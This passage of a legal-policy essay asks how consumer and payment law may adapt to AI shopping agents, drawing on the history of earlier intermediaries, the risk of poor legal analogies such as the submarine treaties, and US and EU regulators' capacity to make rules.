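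So the quality of a rule may depend less on when it was written than on how much its drafters had to predict. Legislators can decide early who pays when something goes wrong, because that takes little knowledge of the technology. They have more reason to wait before prescribing a button, a label or a protocol. Busch largely agrees, expecting rules about button text and font size to lose their value but the requirement of genuine consent to survive. He wants the EU to clarify now how existing law applies and close the worst gaps, but to wait to translate its design rules into technical standards until it is clearer which standards will be widely adopted.

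Bennett Moses cautions that a statute can work badly when people start doing something new, even if it names no technology. Whether courts, agencies and law reform bodies keep revisiting it therefore matters more than good wording. The 1999 definition of an electronic agent happens to fit today's software without amendment. But the definition of a "person" in US payment law, which also names no particular technology, may leave a consumer paying for an unwanted desk.

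The two camps also partly agree on how to limit mistakes. Easterbrook wanted rights that were easy to reverse, and Bartholomew and Becher want laws on shopping agents to expire unless legislators renew them. The airline display rule offers mixed evidence for expiry. When it ended, officials had to ask whether they still needed it, but the Department of Transportation took until 2016 to write a rule covering the flight search sites that consumers had started using in the meantime.

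Another of Easterbrook's ideas that has held up well is his 1996 suggestion that files could carry their own copying terms, which computers would read and settle automatically under private standards. Busch's "compliance by protocol" is a compulsory version of this, in which the software that connects agents to shops would carry the information and consent that consumer law requires. Easterbrook and Busch disagree about who should write the standard, but they are closer than their views on timing suggest.

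Crootof and Ard point out that regulators can also learn without waiting, because a temporary restriction can force developers to hand over information while a design is still easy to change. They also acknowledge that waiting can be sensible. In the late 1960s and 1970s, some international lawyers proposed new legal regimes for weather control, but the technology never arrived.

### Arguing from old intermediaries to new ones

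The case for using this history to say something about AI agents can be set out in four premises.

1. AI agents take over tasks in a purchase that the law assumed a buyer or a shop's staff would perform, as earlier intermediaries did.
2. Courts, legislators and regulators dealt with earlier intermediaries quickly or slowly for reasons that can be identified, and not by chance.
3. Those reasons apply to AI agents too.
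4. The institutions that have to respond work much as they did before.

If all four hold, the record is a reasonable guide to which rules will adapt quickly and which will not.

The premise about shared tasks is strongest for a shop's own AI agent, which does a clerk's job for the clerk's employer. It is weaker for an agent that chooses and pays on its owner's behalf, which no intermediary in the table did. Catalogues, search engines and marketplaces influenced buyers, who then decided for themselves. The nearest older parallels are servants, spouses and brokers who bought on someone's account, and the law about them developed from relationships in which the seller could often ask the buyer what had been agreed.

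A poor legal analogy can do lasting damage. Crootof and Ard's best example is the submarine. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 held submarines to the rules for surface warships, which had to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. Submarines had no room to take them aboard, so navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, though it is technically still in force. Several analogies for AI agents are already in use. The CMA compares a shop's agent to staff, the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's assistant a tool, and Senator Warner's bill treats an agent's operator somewhat like an adviser. These need not conflict. Crootof and Ard suggest that a self-driving truck could count as a vehicle for the speed limit and as a servant when a court decides whether its owner must pay for a crash. The danger is that a court will carry "tool" over from hacking law to payment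 law just because the word is already in use.

The premise about causes rests on eight cases picked with hindsight, and each of the four explanations has an exception. The point about organized interests covers most of the exceptions, but it was drawn from them, so the fit is weak evidence. Two cases outside the table modestly support it. Manufacturers gained from the contract requirement, and it lasted, while nobody powerful depended on freeing robo-advisers from their duties, and the SEC faced little trouble. A historian could probably find cases that point the other way.

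AI agents differ from paid search because powerful companies stand on both sides. Amazon wants to keep outside agents off its site and AI companies want to get in, so their dispute went from a complaint in November 2025 to an appeal ruling in August 2026. Powerful companies aren't fighting over who pays when an agent buys an unwanted $400 desk, and no appeal court has ruled on that question. Law about AI agents could therefore develop quickly, but not in the buyer's favor.

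Another difficulty is how fast the technology changes. On Forter's network, agents went from mostly using commerce protocols to mostly using shops' ordinary web pages in less than three months in autumn 2026. Even the shortest interval in the table, three years, would leave regulators writing rules for agents that had already changed many times.

The premise about institutions may be the weakest in the United States. Between 1972 and 1975 the FTC issued rules on doorstep sales, late delivery and consumer credit that covered much of what fraud law had not. An agency today would find that hard to repeat. Dickinson describes how decades of added procedure and the fear of lawsuits have led agencies to avoid making rules and rely on guidance and individual cases instead. Authority over AI agents is also divided among several regulators. Crootof and Ard cite a tractor full of software that arguably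 falls under as many as ten American agencies. Four British regulators issued a joint statement to try to avoid that kind of confusion.

The historical record may be too pessimistic a guide to AI agents. Many of the slow adaptations concerned losses too small to be worth a buyer's time, but software can now find the receipt, write the complaint and pursue the refund. If a million people's agents each disputed a $15 charge, the seller would face more organized opposition than mail-order companies did from customers whose orders arrived late. Companies would respond with software of their own, and it is hard to say which side would gain more.
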